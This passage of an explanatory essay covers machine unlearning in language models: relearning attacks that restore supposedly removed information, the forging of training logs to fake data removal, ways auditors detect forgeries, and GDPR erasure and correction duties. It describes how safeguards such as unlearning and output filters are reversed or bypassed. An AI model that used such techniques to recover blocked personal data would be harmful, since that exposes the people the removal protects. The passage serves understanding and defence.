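Most of these failures concern older methods, and newer ones do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Activations vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Existing methods mostly change the few dominant directions, which further training restores most easily. A method that changes the minor directions allowed much less recovery, including on the set of dated events that Deeb and Roger used. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery also drops if the developer paraphrases the material in many ways before making the model forget it. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists recovery better than several older ones but still falls short of retraining.

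Retraining isn't a perfect standard in practice either. Liu and colleagues retrained models without exact copies of certain passages, but the models could still complete many of those passages because they had learned them from near-duplicates. An approximate method that targets a passage's content might do better than retraining without only the exact wording.

Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that safety doesn't require complete removal, since making the information hard to reach may be enough. Recovering it by further training requires the ability to change the weights, which the woman's neighbours don't have if a company runs the model on its own computers and lets nobody train it further. Weight changes that still block the information when questions are rephrased or translated, combined with a filter, would protect her reasonably well at a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining.

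The case is much weaker once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train them further. It is also weak for the official, who has to plan for skilled and patient people. The newer methods have withstood the recovery tests researchers have tried, but they might still fail tests nobody has thought of yet.

### The same weights from different data

Even someone who could read the weights perfectly might be unable to tell whether a page had contributed to them. Thudi and colleagues start from the fact that each training step uses the average gradient of a batch. Suppose a model had a single weight, and the page called for a change of 6 while another page in the batch called for 2. The average is 4. Two other pages that call for 3 and 5 also average 4, so they move the weight to the same place. An exact match is much harder to find in a real model, which has billions of weights,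 but Thudi and colleagues prove that close matches exist under realistic assumptions, and they found some for standard models and datasets.

They compare a model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and an identical brick from another friend is still in the box, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle as it is. A builder who is good at painting can make other bricks look like the missing one.

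In the same way, a dishonest developer could take its training log, replace each batch that contained her page with one that didn't, and present the result as the record of a retraining. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The weights would be unchanged, yet they would satisfy any definition of unlearning that requires only that someone could have reached them without her page. Thudi and colleagues conclude that weights alone can't certify removal. A developer has to use a procedure that removes the influence of the data, and an outsider has to be able to verify that the developer followed it.

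Later papers suggest that forged logs are less of a threat than they seemed. An auditor can repeat a training step and check whether it leads to the recorded weights, allowing for tiny rounding differences between computers. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing forgeries miss the recorded weights by far more than these rounding differences, often by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor with the log would notice.

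Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how common suitable replacements are. For a tolerance of ε, which here is the permitted mismatch between gradients, they prove that the size of the set of replacements shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values that describe a piece of data and r depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance shrinks this limit by a factor of about a quadrillion. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor could spot. The proof treats data as continuous numbers, however, and web text often contains exact copies. If two sites carry the same page about the woman, the developer can swap one for the other without any painting.

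These replies help an auditor who has the training log and can rerun parts of it, but not someone who has only the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof of the unlearning process that is meant to resist known kinds of forging. The proof would let outsiders confirm that the developer had carried out the procedure, but not that the procedure was a good one.

Forging casts doubt on claims that data has been removed, but hardly any on a successful extraction. If a model recites forty words of the songwriter's lyric, it is no defence that other data could in theory have produced the same weights, because that data would have to contain the lyric in some form or be very strange.

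### Erasure and correction under the GDPR

Besides the right of access, the EU's GDPR already gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (Article 16) and, in certain cases, to have data about them erased (Article 17). In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) reviewed how these two rights apply to models that contain personal data and concluded that developers can't yet meet many of the requirements in practice.

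Lawyers disagree about whether someone can demand retraining. Grasshoff and colleagues quote one view that people can, because no other method has a proven guarantee. CNIL is more lenient and weighs the harm to the person against the cost to the developer. It says that a developer may in principle refuse a public figure who wants to disappear from a large language model, given the cost of retraining, but must in principle find a solution if a model built for insurers reveals the settlement of somebody's claim. The woman's case falls between these examples. Her address is more sensitive than a politician's job title, but a single address is unlikely to justify retraining a large commercial model.

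If retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends a filter, provided the developer shows that people can't get around it. A filter can also be used until the next retraining, which may come after the GDPR's deadline for a response. Grasshoff and colleagues see such filters as little more than an emergency measure, because the data remains in the model and people have found ways past them. Their reading fits the word "erasure" better, but CNIL's is easier to carry out. CNIL adds that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

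The developer first has to find the person's data in the model. CNIL accepts that a developer may be able to show that it can't do this, and Grasshoff and colleagues warn that this could become a loophole. They also found no standard way to verify the result of an approximate removal method.

After a developer teaches a model the woman's new address, the weights may still contain the old one as well. Grasshoff and colleagues describe correction as erasure followed by relearning, so it has all the difficulties of unlearning. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it may fine-tune a model to correct an error, and block the information if that doesn't work. It can also make ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about the person. That may well help a man whom ChatGPT has called a criminal, but a woman who complains that ChatGPT gives out her old address presumably doesn't want it to find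 her new one.

Copies of the model create a further difficulty. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation to tell those who received the data about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the organisation made the data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others of an erasure request, but the GDPR has no matching duty for corrections. CNIL expects developers to send users an updated model and, if necessary, to require them by contract to use it. That is realistic for a handful of business customers but not for Meta's Llama models, which have been downloaded more than a billion times.

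Many of those people also fine-tune or combine the models and share the results. Grasshoff and colleagues call such descendants "models in the dark", because neither the original developer nor the woman is likely to know about them. Erasing something from the original model doesn't change its descendants. Releasing a corrected version can even do harm, because someone who has both versions can compare them and sometimes reconstruct what the developer removed.
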